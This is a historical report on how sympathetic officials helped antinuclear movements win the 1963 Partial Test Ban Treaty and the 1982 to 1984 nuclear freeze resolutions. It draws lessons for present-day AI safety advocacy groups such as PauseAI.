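# Sympathetic leaders in government: the antinuclear record and AI safety

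## What an ally in high office can do for a movement

Between 1945 and 1991, antinuclear movements in dozens of countries campaigned to limit or abolish nuclear weapons. They never came close to abolition. The gains they did see came when a president, a general secretary or a bloc of legislators shared some of their goals. Political scientists call such people elite allies. The gains included the 1963 treaty that banned American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians still disagree about how much the allies, the movements and largely unrelated causes each contributed. This question now matters to people campaigning for limits on artificial intelligence, who must decide how much effort to put into winning over officials, legislators and company heads.

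### The arms race and its protesters

The United States built the first atomic bombs and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Both countries then developed the hydrogen bomb, which uses nuclear fusion and can be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Through the 1950s they tested these weapons in the open air, spreading radioactive fallout far beyond the test sites. At the end of the decade they added long-range missiles, on land and in submarines, which cut the warning time of an attack to half an hour or less.

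By the 1980s the American and Soviet arsenals held tens of thousands of warheads, and the political disputes were about particular missiles. The MX was a large American land-based missile with several warheads, each able to strike a different target. The SS-20 was a Soviet intermediate-range missile that could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded to it by basing two American weapons in Europe, the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched cruise missile, which flies low like a small pilotless aircraft. The arms race ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

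The historian Lawrence Wittner (2013), in *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, counts three waves of protest, each larger than the one before. In the late 1940s atomic scientists, pacifists, advocates of world government and survivors of the bombings in Japan called for international control of the bomb, until the Cold War drowned them out. Hydrogen bomb tests set off a second wave in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament drew as many as 150,000 people to its marches between London and Aldermaston, a weapons research site. The main American groups were Women Strike for Peace and the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). After the 1963 treaty many supporters concluded that the danger had passed, and others moved on to the Vietnam War. The third wave grew from the late 1970s. It opposed the new missiles in Europe and,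 in the United States, called for a "nuclear freeze", in which both sides would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and an estimated five million joined demonstrations in various countries in the autumn of 1983.

Wittner believes the antinuclear movement is the missing part of the explanation for why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Wittner lists India's government among those that changed course in response to agitation, but India went on to test weapons in 1998. A more serious problem is that protest grew when the arms race became more frightening, which also gave governments their own reasons to negotiate. Wittner's quotations from officials are stronger evidence, and any account of these years has to address them.

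AI safety advocates want to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Their movement is younger and much smaller than the antinuclear one, and consists of research groups, campaign organisations and, lately, some unions and religious bodies. Some advocates want governments to require developers to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, before release. Others go further and want a pause in developing them. PauseAI, which wants a formal moratorium, drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October under the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with partners that included a nurses' union and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) range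 from PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute to the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The crowds are still tiny compared with those at antinuclear protests. About two dozen people came to a San Francisco protest in September, reports Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, and the hundreds who marched in London on 5 December were objecting partly to the environmental impact of data centres. A movement this small has more reason than most to look for allies in office, and it has begun to find them. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more AI engineers and scientists must give warning before Congress regulates the industry.

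### Believers, vote-seekers and opponents who give way

In this report, an elite ally is a person with formal power, such as an official, a legislator or the head of a company, who supports at least part of a movement's aim. Academic definitions are usually narrower. *Performing Allyship* (Farah 2017), a study of women's groups in Morocco, follows the political scientist Marco Giugni in requiring that allies be responsive to the movement and able to change policy. It distinguishes allies from "institutional activists", who hold office and also belong to the movement's organisations, and it leaves out business leaders because they do not make policy directly. Leaving them out makes little difference for nuclear weapons, but for AI it would exclude the people who decide whether to train and release a system.

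Some allies are believers, who would still hold the movement's aim if the movement disappeared. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner describes Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, as both "a true believer in nuclear disarmament" and "a movement convert". A leader's belief can therefore look independent when a treaty is signed and still owe something to campaigners of an earlier decade.

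Vote-seeking politicians adopt a movement's aim because voters want it. The congressional Democrats who began to court disarmament groups in the 1980s and fought the MX missile fit this description at least partly. In a survey of research on European parties, Farah notes that a party in opposition is more willing to back a movement than a party in government, because it wants to broaden its support and does not yet have to deliver. The politicians most willing to help a movement therefore often lack the power to do so.

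An opponent in office may also concede under pressure. Such a leader is an ally only in a loose sense, but a reluctant agreement is as valid as a willing one. By Wittner's account, Dwight Eisenhower had no interest in nuclear arms control when he became president in 1953. By 1957 he was telling government weapons scientists, who wanted to go on testing, that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The next year he accepted a voluntary moratorium on tests, though he grumbled that testing was "not evil" and that people had merely come to think it was.

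The differences matter most after public protest fades. A leader who believes in the cause may continue without the movement's support. One who wanted votes probably won't, and one who signed a measure reluctantly may look for a way to reverse it. Few politicians fit one description for a whole career, so each label applies to a particular decision and has to be justified each time.

### What an ally can supply

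A movement cannot pass a law or sign a treaty. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides policymaking into setting the agenda, settling the content of a proposal, passing it and implementing it. An ally can help at every stage, but more at some than at others.

A place on the agenda is what movements can most often win on their own, and Amenta and colleagues report that protest has its greatest influence there. A senator who introduces a resolution or calls a hearing speeds up the process and forces colleagues to take a position, but a big enough march can do some of that. Such a senator is also not very hard to find. Andrews and Edwards (2004), reviewing research on advocacy groups, cite the view that somebody in political office will eventually listen to almost any interest. They also suggest that weak groups may ally with weak officials,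 who add little to what the groups could do alone.

Access to decisions lets a movement be heard when officials settle the terms. Mass movements often use this access badly. The Townsend Plan, an American movement for old-age pensions, gained almost a million members very quickly in 1934 but, as Amenta and colleagues recount, could not present coherent testimony in Congress. An ally in office can tell campaigners which clause is still open and who is wavering, and can argue their case in meetings they do not attend. However, Andrews and Edwards warn that researchers have trouble telling influence from co-optation, in which an official adopts a movement's language or takes on its people and so reduces its pressure without meeting its demand. The Moroccan activists whom Farah interviewed made a similar distinction. Many officials made the same claims as they did, but the activists regarded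 few of them as allies. They wanted people who would work with them and exert leverage over other powerful people.

A movement needs allies in office for their votes and signatures, which nobody else can supply. In the United States, the president has to conclude a treaty and two thirds of the Senate has to approve it. A new missile needs funding every year, so Congress can cripple the program by withholding the money. Wittner notes that the Reagan administration secured funds for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles originally proposed.

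Someone then has to carry out the decision. Andrews and Edwards point out that unfavourable implementation can make a law merely symbolic, but they also describe officials who worked to strengthen enforcement. Administrators at the National Air Pollution Control Administration, a US agency, needed the movement about as much as it needed them, so they paid for local workshops on air quality to build a constituency for tougher enforcement. In arms control, negotiators, inspectors and the armed services carry out the decisions, and a president who wants a treaty may lead departments that don't.

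Amenta and colleagues list military policy among the subjects that movements find hardest to shift, which is a reason to expect allies to matter more in the nuclear cases than in a dispute over, say, local pollution. This is only an expectation, however. Farah pooled 1,384 statistical tests from 47 articles, on many kinds of movement, and found that the presence of elite allies did not strongly predict favourable policy change. Pointing to a sympathetic president therefore does little to show that the president changed policy, unless one also considers what would have happened otherwise.

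### Two counterfactual questions

The test for each case is whether the result would have come without the ally, and whether the ally would have acted without the movement. Both questions concern events that never took place. Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that analysts who cannot run experiments must show causation in one of two ways. They can imagine the cause away and ask whether the effect would still have followed, or they can look for other real cases in which the cause was absent. A single case on its own contains too little information. Fearon defines "degrees of freedom" as the number of cases minus the number of proposed causes minus one, which gives minus one for one treaty and one proposed cause. Historians of a single treaty are therefore arguing from an imagined alternative, whether they admit it or not. Nobody can know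 for certain how that alternative would have turned out, and Fearon advises stating it openly and defending it.

*The Strategist*'s "How much does Trump matter?" describes one way to estimate how much an ally mattered, which is to imagine the leader's most plausible rival in office instead. For Kennedy and the test ban, that rival is Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election. For Gorbachev, it is another member of the Soviet leadership in 1985. Good Authority, discussing the work of the political scientist Fred Greenstein, suggests that leaders are nearly interchangeable in routine business and in emergencies with only one sensible response, but that individuals matter in the wide range of situations between. Most arms control decisions seem to fall in that range.

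On the second question, Amenta and colleagues require that a benefit would not have appeared without the movement. They would accept evidence that campaigners changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes of key legislators, or the speed and manner of implementation. A movement can therefore be partly responsible for a benefit. For example, a president might have sought a treaty without the movement, but later and on weaker terms.

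Eisenhower's 1958 moratorium shows how the counterfactual test works and how it can fail to give a clear answer. His opponent in the 1956 election, Adlai Stevenson, had campaigned for an end to hydrogen bomb tests, so the halt would probably have come without Eisenhower, perhaps sooner. Eisenhower's complaints about public opinion suggest that he would not have acted without the protests. But the Soviet Union had begun a unilateral halt in March 1958, which embarrassed Washington before the same public that the protesters had alarmed, and it is hard to say how much effect either pressure would have had alone.

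If the ally would not have acted without the movement, and another leader would not have acted in the ally's place, then both were necessary and it makes little sense to divide the credit by percentage. We would expect this under the joint-effect hypothesis, the idea that protest changes policy only when it coincides with powerful allies, favourable public opinion, or both. If the ally would have acted anyway, the movement can be credited only with affecting the timing and terms of the policy. If any plausible leader would have done the same, the explanation is either pressure that would have reached all of them or something else, such as cost or a change in the military balance.

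### Diaries, minutes, memoirs and votes

Diaries come closest to recording a leader's private beliefs, because the writer does not yet know how events will turn out. An entry expressing horror at nuclear war years before the marches began would be good evidence that the leader's concern was sincere. A diary's silence on the subject is much weaker evidence of indifference, because busy people leave things out and some diarists write partly for future readers.

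Meeting minutes record the reasons officials give one another. In February 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, that a concession on missiles would "be our response to the state of public opinion in the world". Wittner stresses that the remark was secret, so Gorbachev was not saying it for a Western audience. But a leader in a meeting is usually trying to win over his colleagues, and may choose the argument most likely to persuade them, even if a different one convinced him.

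Memoirs are the easiest of these sources to use and the most likely to mislead. People write them knowing which policies succeeded, and a leader who gave way to protest has good reason to remember having intended the change all along. An adviser who wanted the treaty may instead give the campaigners too much credit. Memory also fades, and Wittner relies on a memoir that Secretary of State George Shultz published in 1993 for what Ronald Reagan told him in October 1983. For the White House's view of the freeze campaign, Wittner relies partly on a 1999 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. McFarlane had organised the effort against the freeze, yet he said that officials took it seriously as a threat to congressional support for new weapons. Such an admission from an opponent deserves more trust than a friend's tribute, although someone who has defeated a movement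 may also like to remember it as strong.

Roll-call votes are public and dated, so researchers don't have to rely on anyone's memory and can compare the votes with polls or protests in a member's own district. But the votes don't show a member's motives. Andrews and Edwards add that studies of roll calls may overlook the earlier work of getting an issue considered. The choice of measure can also determine the finding. In *Protest and Opportunities*, Kolb compares two studies of the American civil rights movement and equal employment law. Paul Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no influence, while Wayne Santoro scored how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong influence. Anyone who counts sponsors of the freeze resolutions in Congress, or of an AI bill, is making the same choice as Burstein.

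## Kennedy, Khrushchev and the 1963 test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the earliest clear case in which a mass antinuclear movement had allies at the top of both superpowers. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, giving up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space but keeping the right to test underground. In the months before the treaty, Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who helped lead the main American campaign against testing, carried messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev. Because of this, historians can trace the movement's role more closely here than in most cases.

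### The campaign against fallout

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Bravo, exploded with a force of 15 megatons, nearly twice what the testers expected. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and one of them later died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 radioactive strontium began to show up in American wheat and milk. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes a nationwide "full-blown fallout scare". The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the weapons, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised doubts.

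SANE announced itself in November 1957 with a newspaper advertisement calling on all countries to stop nuclear testing at once. Cousins wrote it, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. By late 1959, a year into the voluntary moratorium, 77 percent of Americans wanted it to continue. In May 1960 thousands of people came to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden in New York.

The 1961 pamphlet *A Nuclear test ban treaty now*, by the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), called for an inspected end to all tests. It rejected a "half-treaty" that would ban tests in the atmosphere and only the larger ones underground, arguing that such a treaty would have few political or military advantages. The 1963 treaty was weaker still, because it set no limit on the size of underground tests. SANE did foresee a Senate fight over ratification, and urged supporters to start preparing for it more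 than two years before it came.

### Cousins between Washington and Moscow

The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when Khrushchev resumed testing and Kennedy followed. The two countries exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Their negotiators could not agree on inspections. A small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies.

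Cousins became involved in the dispute through the Vatican. He had helped start a series of unofficial meetings between American and Soviet citizens. One was in session in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and its members relayed messages between Pope John XXIII and the two governments. The Pope then asked Cousins to go to Moscow and seek the release of a Ukrainian archbishop. Before leaving, Cousins met Kennedy and asked whether he also had a message to send. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Kennedy wanted him to convince Khrushchev that the administration sought peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a way to achieve them. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December. A few days later, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept inspections after all, but only two or three a year.

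At first the offer made matters worse. The Americans had treated eight to ten inspections a year as sufficient, and Kennedy would consider six or even five, but Khrushchev had already persuaded his colleagues to accept three, believing this would settle the matter. A Soviet official named Zhukov explained the grievance to Cousins, who passed it on to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. According to Rusk's record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Zhukov traced the low figure to a conversation with Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and warned that Soviet policy would change if Khrushchev had no results to show for seeking agreement with the West.

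Kennedy spent 80 minutes with Cousins on 12 March 1963 and asked him to go back. In April, at his retreat on the Black Sea, Khrushchev was angry and suspicious. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986), held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Cousins recalled packing his briefcase and saying he was going home to confess failure to the president and to his own wife and daughters. He said Khrushchev then told him to sit down and agreed to start again. Cousins was describing his own role 23 years later, and accounts of the timing differ. He placed the moment on the second day of talks, while Wittner, citing Cousins's earlier book, has Khrushchev relent at the end of a single six-hour conversation.

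Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to offer the Soviet people an end to the Cold War, and on 30 April he proposed doing so in a speech. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, drew on a draft by Cousins, and Kennedy delivered the speech at American University on 10 June. In it he announced high-level talks in Moscow and promised to hold no more atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none. Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, later wrote that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July he dropped his insistence on a complete ban, and negotiators meeting in Moscow later that month agreed on a limited one in ten days.

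Cousins never settled the dispute over inspections that Kennedy had sent him to settle. On 15 July Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection, and the treaty avoided the problem by leaving out the tests that were hard to detect from abroad. The Moscow talks did not originate with Cousins either; Kimball and Boese, in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, trace them to an American and British proposal of April 1963. He has a much better claim to credit for the speech, and probably for some of Khrushchev's patience that spring. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and overlooked but concedes that it was small, which seems about right.

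### Soviet weapons scientists and Pugwash

The United States suggested a ban on all but underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Some Soviet nuclear weapons designers wanted him to accept it.

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, calculated in the late 1950s that a single one-megaton explosion, even of a supposedly "clean" bomb, would cause 6,600 deaths over the following 8,000 years. When Khrushchev told his scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, Sakharov was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov (sakharov.space). Sakharov then helped build the most powerful bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested that October. The next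 year he tried and failed to stop another test, which he considered technically pointless. In a passage of his writings reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he suggested that the laboratories could manage without full-scale tests by doing more calculations on computers and dropping the rule that no untested device could enter service.

Viktor Adamskii, a theoretical physicist at the Arzamas-16 weapons laboratory, describes in *Dear Mr. Krushchev* how he and his colleagues tried to persuade the leadership to accept a treaty that exempted underground tests. The American Institute of Physics credits Sakharov with finally convincing the Soviet leaders, but the evidence is thin. Khrushchev had rebuffed Sakharov in 1961 and 1962, and nobody knows whether Khrushchev ever read Adamskii's proposal. Still, the physicists had shown that people inside the Soviet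 weapons programme could accept a limited ban, which was useful to know once progress on a complete ban had stalled.

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, gave Soviet and Western scientists a place to discuss such matters in private. Drawing on Russian archives and interviews with participants on both sides, Evangelista concludes in *Unarmed Forces* that such transnational networks were at times crucial to Soviet policy, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society and strengthened the case for moderate responses. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) adds that officials in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as amateurs, and that the scientists' personal credibility won them a hearing. However, four years of meetings had not kept Khrushchev from resuming tests in 1961, so their influence probably depended on his already wanting an agreement.

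### The bargain with the Joint Chiefs

The treaty still needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, disliked it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its lead only by testing "in all environments". *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) concludes that the chiefs would have doomed the treaty if they had testified against it.

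Kennedy won them over with promises. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told senators that the chiefs would support the treaty if the government adopted four safeguards. Time magazine listed them as "comprehensive and aggressive" underground testing, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets cheated, and better detection. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator influential on nuclear matters, wanted the details in writing. Kennedy then gave written assurances to both parties' Senate leaders in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). He pledged that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" and that the laboratories would have the money to develop new weapons.

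Kennedy also needed public support, so Cousins and others formed the Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban at his request. On a tape from 7 August, described in the Miller Center's *Meetings* (1963), Kennedy thanks the members and goes over their advertising plans. Cousins met congressional leaders and debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known opponent, on television. He later recalled that letters to Congress had shifted from 15 to 1 against a test ban to nearly even, and he credited Kennedy's own appeals for the change.

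The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Time wrote that week that the outcome had never been in serious doubt, though Cousins remembered that the treaty "just squeaked through". The chiefs had received their promises by then, so the margin does not show that Kennedy could have won without their support. The committee may have persuaded some senators, but it could hardly have made up for the opposition of four generals and admirals.

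### Allies with reasons of their own

Both leaders wanted a treaty for reasons that had little to do with protest. The missile crisis had frightened them both. Kennedy worried most about the spread of nuclear weapons, and said in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China alarmed him in particular. He hoped a treaty would isolate Beijing, and his advisers considered joint action with Moscow against the Chinese nuclear programme. Khrushchev feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, and as his alliance with China broke down, he had good reason to seek better relations with Washington.

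Concern about new nuclear powers only partly explains the treaty they signed, because a country could still develop a bomb by testing underground, and some of Kennedy's advisers doubted that a limited ban would stop anyone. The treaty did deal with the fallout that had alarmed the public, so popular pressure helps explain why the leaders wanted a limited treaty when they couldn't have a complete one. Ease of detection explains much of the rest, since noticing an explosion in the open air didn't require inspectors on Soviet soil.

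Several officials gave the public more credit than this. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote of persistent pressure from leaders and movements around the world, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, agreed that world opinion was the main cause of the treaty. Wittner reports that Wiesner named SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling as having done the most to push Kennedy toward it. Wiesner wanted an even wider ban and may have overstated his own side's influence. Seaborg's account is harder to discount because his agency ran the nuclear tests.

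With Khrushchev willing, Nixon might well have signed such a treaty as president. He had been vice president when Eisenhower offered Moscow an atmospheric ban in April 1959, and John McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had favoured that ban because underground testing could continue. It is much harder to imagine Nixon sending the co-chairman of SANE to Moscow or giving the American University speech. Without the visit and the speech, the talks could easily have dragged on until Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in October 1964.

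Kennedy would probably have wanted some kind of test ban even without SANE. But the governments were negotiating about tests at all largely because people had spent years objecting to fallout. The movement's biggest contribution to the treaty may therefore have come in the 1950s, before Kennedy took office and Cousins began his shuttle diplomacy.

### Underground testing and the movement's decline

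The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts 815 American and 496 Soviet underground tests. About 700 of the American tests came after the treaty, roughly two a month for almost thirty years. Burr and Montford write that the treaty made arms development easier by making underground tests routine. Fallout dropped sharply, although France and China kept testing in the open air and some underground explosions leaked. One American test in December 1970 threw up a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both superpowers public criticism over possible breaches.

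The antinuclear movement shrank almost immediately after the test ban. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1965. Magazines largely stopped writing about nuclear weapons.

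The Vietnam War later absorbed many activists, but it can't explain the first part of this decline, because President Lyndon Johnson did not send combat units until 1965. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had already noticed the change of mood in January 1964. He blamed the treaty, the easing of the Cuban conflict and vague signs of friendlier relations with Moscow. Friendlier relations alone seem unlikely to have caused the decline, since Boyer notes that opposition to testing had earlier grown when tension eased. A pause in testing wasn't enough to cause it either, since SANE had held its Madison Square Garden rally eighteen months into the superpowers' testing moratorium.

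The new factor in 1963 was a signed and ratified treaty, which the press welcomed as the beginning of the end of the nuclear danger. Kimball and Boese argue that it weakened public pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. The dates fit that explanation better than the others. The treaty probably started the decline in activism, and the Vietnam War then kept many activists from coming back.

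Cousins believed that the months after ratification were the time to press for a complete ban, and that Johnson could have won one as a memorial to Kennedy. Johnson did not try, and the movement no longer had enough supporters to make him. The Soviet Union kept testing underground until Gorbachev declared a moratorium in 1985. The nuclear powers did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

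## The congressional sponsors of the nuclear freeze, 1982 to 1984

The antinuclear movement that formed at the end of the 1970s had a senator's support before it had a mass following. In 1979 the Senate was considering SALT II, a treaty that would cap the number of American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, proposed an amendment under which both countries would stop developing, testing and deploying strategic missiles altogether, according to Christianity Today's *SALT II Only Alternative to Annihilation*. The Senate never voted on the amendment. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked senators to put the treaty aside.

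The amendment had more effect outside the Senate. Hatfield's former legislative aide, Wes Granberg-Michaelson, had become managing editor of a Christian magazine, now called Sojourners. Its co-founder, Jim Wallis, told Randall Kehler about the idea of a freeze. Kehler worked at a peace centre in western Massachusetts and had been unsure what to do about SALT II, which promised some progress but so little that it might make people complacent. A freeze was something he could explain to a neighbour. In *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, an interview for the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, he said Hatfield had taken the idea largely from advisers in the Sojourners community, who had been discussing it with peace activists for a couple of years. If so, the idea came to Hatfield from activists, and his amendment then spread it to others.

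Kehler's group put a freeze on the ballot in about 62 Massachusetts towns and cities in November 1980. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won the presidency the same day. Maar reports in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study of the movement and the Reagan White House, that Reagan carried 33 of the communities that voted on the question and that the freeze passed in 30 of those. Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, had written the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which became the national campaign's founding document.

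### Kennedy's search for a Republican

Edward Kennedy, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts and brother of President John F. Kennedy, came to the freeze later and for more mixed reasons. One of his delegates had written a call for a freeze at the 1980 Democratic convention, but his staff had kept away from it. In January 1982 he held a public meeting in Gardner, a centre of freeze organising, where a woman who had taken the day off work asked why there couldn't be a freeze. He heard the same question at other meetings. *The Making of the Remaking of Edward M. Kennedy*, in Boston magazine, reports that he returned to Washington angry that the freeze was not on his staff's list of projects, and screamed at his foreign policy adviser for a briefing sheet.

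Kennedy wanted a Republican partner, but Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, John Chafee of Rhode Island and Charles Mathias of Maryland all declined. He then settled on Hatfield, who had proposed a freeze in 1979 and who, as a young naval officer, had seen Hiroshima a month after the bombing. Boston magazine judged that Hatfield's name carried less bipartisan weight than the others', but he was a Republican and Kennedy was glad to have him.

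In the House, Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been working on a bill to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted something that would also restrain the countries that already had them. He sent staff to the freeze campaign's conference in Denver. One of his aides, interviewed in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration*, said they went to see whether the movement had "some political potential" that Markey could turn into legislation. Markey sponsored the House version with Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican whose district covered most of the towns in Kehler's first referendum.

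The sponsors announced the resolution on 10 March 1982 at American University, where John Kennedy had given his test ban speech. It had more than 100 backers in the House and about 20 in the Senate. Edward Kennedy then held his own hearing because he did not sit on the committee that handled the resolution. Survivors of Hiroshima were among the witnesses. Two of his aides wrote a book on the freeze, which went on sale within weeks under his and Hatfield's names.

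Congress would almost certainly have had a freeze resolution without Kennedy. Markey's staff were working on one, and Paul Tsongas, the other Massachusetts senator, was outlining his own when Kennedy invited him to sign Kennedy's. Kennedy brought publicity, since he looked likely to run for president in 1984. The Markey aide argued that the White House could have ignored any other sponsor. Reagan's secretary of state attacked the resolution the next day, which drew more attention to it.

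The publicity made campaigners lose control of their timetable. They had planned to spend several years building local support and to approach Congress in 1983 or 1984. Kehler and Forsberg spoke to Kennedy by phone just after the Denver conference, and were both thrilled and worried. "I mean who was going to say no," Kehler said later. The House voted less than five months after the press conference, before the campaign had begun to set up a real lobbying network.

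### Four versions of a freeze

The movement's demand fit on a petition. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a report opposed to the freeze from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reproduced it together with the Kennedy-Hatfield text. By then the Democrat Henry Jackson, who had demanded written safeguards before the 1963 test ban, and the Republican John Warner had proposed a rival resolution. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, explains how the two resolutions differed. The version the House finally passed had many more clauses, which are summarised in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), an entry in a database of congressional votes.

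| | Movement's Call, 1980 | Kennedy-Hatfield, March 1982 | Jackson-Warner, March 1982 | House text, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing of the freeze** | Both countries "should adopt" one | Both should "decide when and how" to achieve one | Only at "equal and sharply reduced levels" | Negotiators should pursue an "immediate" freeze, but also decide when and how |
| **What stops** | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, missiles and new nuclear aircraft | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | Growth beyond the new, lower levels | Much as in Kennedy-Hatfield, except for submarines and one-for-one replacements |
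| **Reductions** | After the freeze | After the freeze, by annual percentages or similar means | Before the freeze | After the freeze, within a period that negotiators would set |
| **New US weapons in the meantime** | No provision | "Special attention" to destabilising weapons | Allowed | Expressly allowed until both countries ratify an agreement |

The sponsors first diluted the freeze in their own draft. Forsberg wanted the two governments to adopt a freeze, whereas Kennedy and Hatfield wanted them to decide when and how to have one. Maar counts the "when and how" phrase among the failings of the final House resolution, but it had been in the text since March 1982. Kehler remembered the version that came to a vote that August as "the pure freeze", though it too contained the phrase. Some such wording was hard to avoid, because a resolution could only recommend an aim. Congress cannot order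 the Soviet Union to stop building missiles, and the president conducts negotiations.

Jackson and Warner made a much bigger change by putting reductions before the freeze. Their resolution let the United States keep building weapons, and deploy the new Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe, until both sides had cut their forces to equal levels, which might take many years or never happen. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that the White House helped to draft it. Reagan endorsed it on 31 March, and it soon had 61 sponsors in the Senate, three times as many as Kennedy-Hatfield. Senators could now tell constituents that they supported "a freeze" without having to oppose any weapon.

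Behind the manoeuvre was a disagreement about the nuclear balance. Kennedy's supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal and that this made it a good time to stop. Jackson's supporters thought the Soviet Union was ahead in important respects and that a freeze would make its lead permanent. Lowenthal and Freedman described a mixed balance, in which the Soviet Union had more launchers and newer missiles and the United States had more warheads and better accuracy. They also doubted that either side could easily monitor a halt in production, since earlier treaties had mostly limited launchers, which satellites can count.

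### Defeat by two votes, then a long debate

In June 1982 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee chose a resolution that praised Reagan's proposals for arms reduction talks and did not mention a freeze. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 28 to 8 for a version of the Kennedy-Hatfield freeze resolution that also called for prompt approval of SALT II. Reagan wrote to every member of the House, warning that the committee's resolution would leave "dangerous asymmetries" and revive a flawed treaty. He asked them to support a substitute from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, which put reductions first.

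On 5 August the House adopted Broomfield's substitute by 204 votes to 202 (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, 1982). Fifty-three Democrats voted for it and 27 Republicans against. Campaigners said they had lost by one vote. One member changing sides would indeed have defeated the substitute by producing a tie. The House then passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125, bringing its official position close to Jackson-Warner's.

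The narrow defeat gave local groups a target for the autumn elections. That November, freeze measures passed on 25 of 28 state and local ballots. The Markey aide estimated that the new House had 20 or 30 more supporters of the freeze, but he did not think the issue had elected many of them, because voters cared more about the recession.

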